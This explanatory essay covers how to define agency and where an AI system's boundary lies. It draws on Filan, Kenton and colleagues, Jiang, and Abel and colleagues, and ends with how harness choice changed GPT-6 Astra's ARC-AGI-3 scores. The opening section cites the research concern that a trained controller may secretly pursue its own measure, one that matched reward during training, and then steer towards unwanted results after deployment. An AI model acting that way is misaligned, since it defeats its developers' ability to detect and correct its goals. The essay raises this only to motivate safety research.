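Filan thinks that agency is a fact about a system's internal mechanism. His example is gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases some quantity. Anyone who reads the program can see that each step increases the quantity a little, without having to imagine what would happen if the program weren't there.

He wants such a definition because engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning may unknowingly select one that searches for actions that score well by some measure of its own. If that measure has matched the reward so far, they can't detect this from the controller's behaviour, and it could steer towards unwanted results after they deploy it. They would want to find this out before running it.

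One reader objected that "optimizer" is only a label for things we don't understand. Bubbles in a pot of boiling water grow, move towards lower pressure, split and merge, so the reader argued that they seem alive until we know the physics. Filan replied that he can understand a simple decision algorithm completely, down to the physical level, and it still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm.

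In a later review of his own argument, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted. Without one, an engineer may not know what to look for in a network. His position also leaves open how much to examine besides the network. A search may take place partly in a network and partly in notes that the network writes and reads back, in which case examining the network alone would miss part of the search.

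### Which parts would adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for agents by experiment. It notes that retargetability doesn't obviously show which part of an optimizing system is the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes its results. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

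Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change chooses left. It also switches if the ice changes so that it slips three times out of four. These responses show that the mouse chooses its actions for their consequences.

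Further experiments distinguish ends from means. If someone hands out the cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese either. A part that still adapted would be responding for some reason other than the effects of its choice. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, which trained policies often fail to do. Another is that the experimenter can change every mechanism in a way that the agents can respond to, which is often impossible in physical systems.

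A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, a trained network with fixed weights generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining would produce a different network. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. A thermostat can still score well on Bostock's measure for correcting changes in temperature. Both results are right, because the thermostat reacts to the temperature but not to a change in how the heater works.

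In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy also makes learning the essential difference. She describes agency as optimization plus learning, meaning an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning, she argues, we have to class AI risk with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

The results of Kenton and colleagues' algorithm depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal. A more realistic example is actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which a *critic* estimates the reward for each action and an *actor* picks an action based on these estimates. If the analyst includes every variable, the algorithm finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate from the critic and a critic whose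 goal is to estimate accurately. If the analyst includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the algorithm finds a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

### Boundaries in reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a robot's motors fall outside the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) explains that this boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. The motors stay in the environment even if the agent knows exactly how they work. The rule is convenient, but it assumes we have already decided what the agent is. Applied literally, it would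 also put a network's weights in the environment, because the network can't rewrite them during a run.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what changes when an analyst moves the boundary. Programs that play Atari games usually reduce the resolution of the screen image before passing it to the network. We can treat this step as part of the environment or the agent. The program makes the same moves either way, but several standard quantities in reinforcement learning theory change.

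Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which are equally likely. There is only one action, and it earns 1 point in A and nothing in B. The learner always predicts 0.5. If we say that the environment presents two different situations, each prediction is off by half a point. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least

0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

which is no guarantee at all, since rewards are never negative. If we say instead that there is one situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner in fact earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions.

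Even the best possible policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Simulated games get their randomness from a number generator, which is deterministic. In a game where the player calls a simulated coin toss, the best policy is always right if the state includes the generator, but no policy can be right more than half the time if the state includes only the screen. A player who is right half the time is therefore optimal when the state is only the screen, but half as good as possible when it includes the generator. Jiang also shows that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner who observes less than the expert does. In the coin game, an expert who could read the generator would call every toss correctly, but the calls would look random to a learner who sees only the screen.

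The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting states doesn't depend on the boundary between agent and environment, because an experimenter can measure it by running the policy many times without deciding where that boundary is. The difference in return between two fixed policies therefore doesn't depend on the boundary either. But "a random policy" isn't fixed until we say what it randomises, such as the forces on a robot's joints or the target angles for its joint controllers.

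### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from particular quantities to agency as a whole. It starts from a common definition, that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that to check each of these four conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. It calls the four choices together a *reference frame*.

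The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person exploring with a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Kenton and colleagues found that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer uses. Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could be said to have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs seems adaptive, but it is also one fixed rule.

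Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Their examples show that an observer has to make choices, but not that all choices are equally good. Assuming that the rock has a goal doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know, while assuming that the mouse wants cheese helps us predict what it will do when someone moves the cheese. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might select frames by how well those frames predict or explain.

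Their view is also more compatible with Filan's than it first appears. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but two physicists who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed and get the same answer. Similarly, people who agree on which machine they are discussing, and on what counts as a search, can examine whether the machine performs one. Physicists can also convert speeds between frames. Nobody has a general rule like this for agency, although Jiang's result about fixed policies shows that some measurements don't need converting.

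### One robot with four boundaries

Suppose a two-legged robot has to walk down a ramp and reach a mat within a minute. A trained network chooses target angles for the joints, and motor controllers designed by engineers move the joints to those angles. The complete robot succeeds in 90 per cent of runs. The table gives invented success rates after we replace everything inside each boundary.

| Inside the boundary | Substitute | Success with substitute | Robot's lead | What the lead includes |
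|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Networks with random weights | 30% | 60 points | Learned weights |
| Network and motor controllers | Motors off, legs swing freely | 40% | 50 points | Learned weights and the engineers' controllers |
| Whole body | A crate of the same weight | 0% | 90 points | All of the above and the shape of the legs |
| Body and training process | A crate, and no training | 0% | 90 points | All of the above and the ability to retrain |

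Only the comparison with random weights isolates the effect of learning, which is 60 points. When the system includes the motor controllers, the lead is only 50 points, even though the system is larger, because the legs in this example swing quite well by themselves and random commands disturb them. Treating those 50 points as the effect of learning would understate it by 10 and also mix in the engineers' work.

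If the boundary includes the whole body, attributing the 90-point lead to learning overstates learning's effect by 30 points. McGeer's passive walker, which has no network and was never trained, could also get a large lead over a crate. Replacing the learned weights with random ones has a 60-point effect wherever we draw the boundary, because moving the boundary doesn't physically change either robot. The boundary determines only whether we count the other 30 points as help from the environment or as part of the robot's own performance.

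Whether the system includes the training process matters when conditions change. Suppose someone covers the ramp with smooth plastic, which reduces the robot's success rate to 35 per cent, and retraining raises it to 85. If the training process is inside the boundary, the system has recovered from a disturbance, and the 50-point gain is attributed to learning. Otherwise, the old policy has failed and someone has replaced it with a better one. Kenton and colleagues would generally count only the system that includes training as an agent. Sutton and Barto's rule puts the boundary around the network, or at most around the part of it that chooses the commands.

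### Language models and their harnesses

To play a game, a language model needs a *harness*, software that sends it the current screen, turns its replies into moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can see. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness matters. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

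The Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long records by *compaction*, which replaces them with a summary. The table gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before replying.

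| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score with each harness was 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The better result was also cheaper, at about $18,800 against $26,100.

The TNW technology news article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from the bottom row that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. These figures support that, but the two effects aren't independent. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, where the score has little room to rise. Changing the harness adds 61.5 points without reasoning and 35.9 at maximum effort. The harness's contribution therefore can't be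 given as a single number, just as the heater's couldn't in the thermostat example.

These figures also don't show that the harness solved the games. ARC-AGI-3's designers screened their levels against random play, so a program that clicked at random would probably score close to zero with either harness. Running such a trivial program would be a useful check on any harness, because some contain strategies of their own. ARC Prize also tried Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help.

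### Who disputed which score

The dispute began before Astra's release. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) objected that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could still see its recent moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again on each move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while producing about a sixth as much output.

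After Astra's release, a widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9 per cent and Sol at 7.8. The two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW noted when it corrected its own report. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who wrote that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels, a figure that comes from the Provider Adapter.

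Both sides have a reasonable case about where the model ends. While Astra works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and adjusts its moves, its weights stay fixed and only the record of its notes and reasoning changes. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system that adapts includes this record, so a harness that discards part of the record removes part of the agent. But ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, a skill the model needs less when its hidden reasoning is preserved. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

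If we fix the harness and swap the models, we measure how much better one model does than another in that harness. This is like replacing a robot's network while leaving its body alone. Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points in the Standard harness, and this comparison doesn't credit Astra with improvements in the software around it. But the lead still depends partly on how well each model suits the harness. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards that reasoning may put them at a disadvantage against a model trained to rely on written notes.

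To find out whether Astra's lead depends on the harness, someone would have to run both models with both harnesses on the same games. These sources give three of the four scores but lack Sol's with the Provider Adapter, since OpenAI's 38.3 per cent comes from the public games and its own harness. Other companies' models would be worth including, because they can also benefit from a better harness. TNW reports that a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. That doesn't guarantee a score of 100 per cent, because extra moves lower the score.
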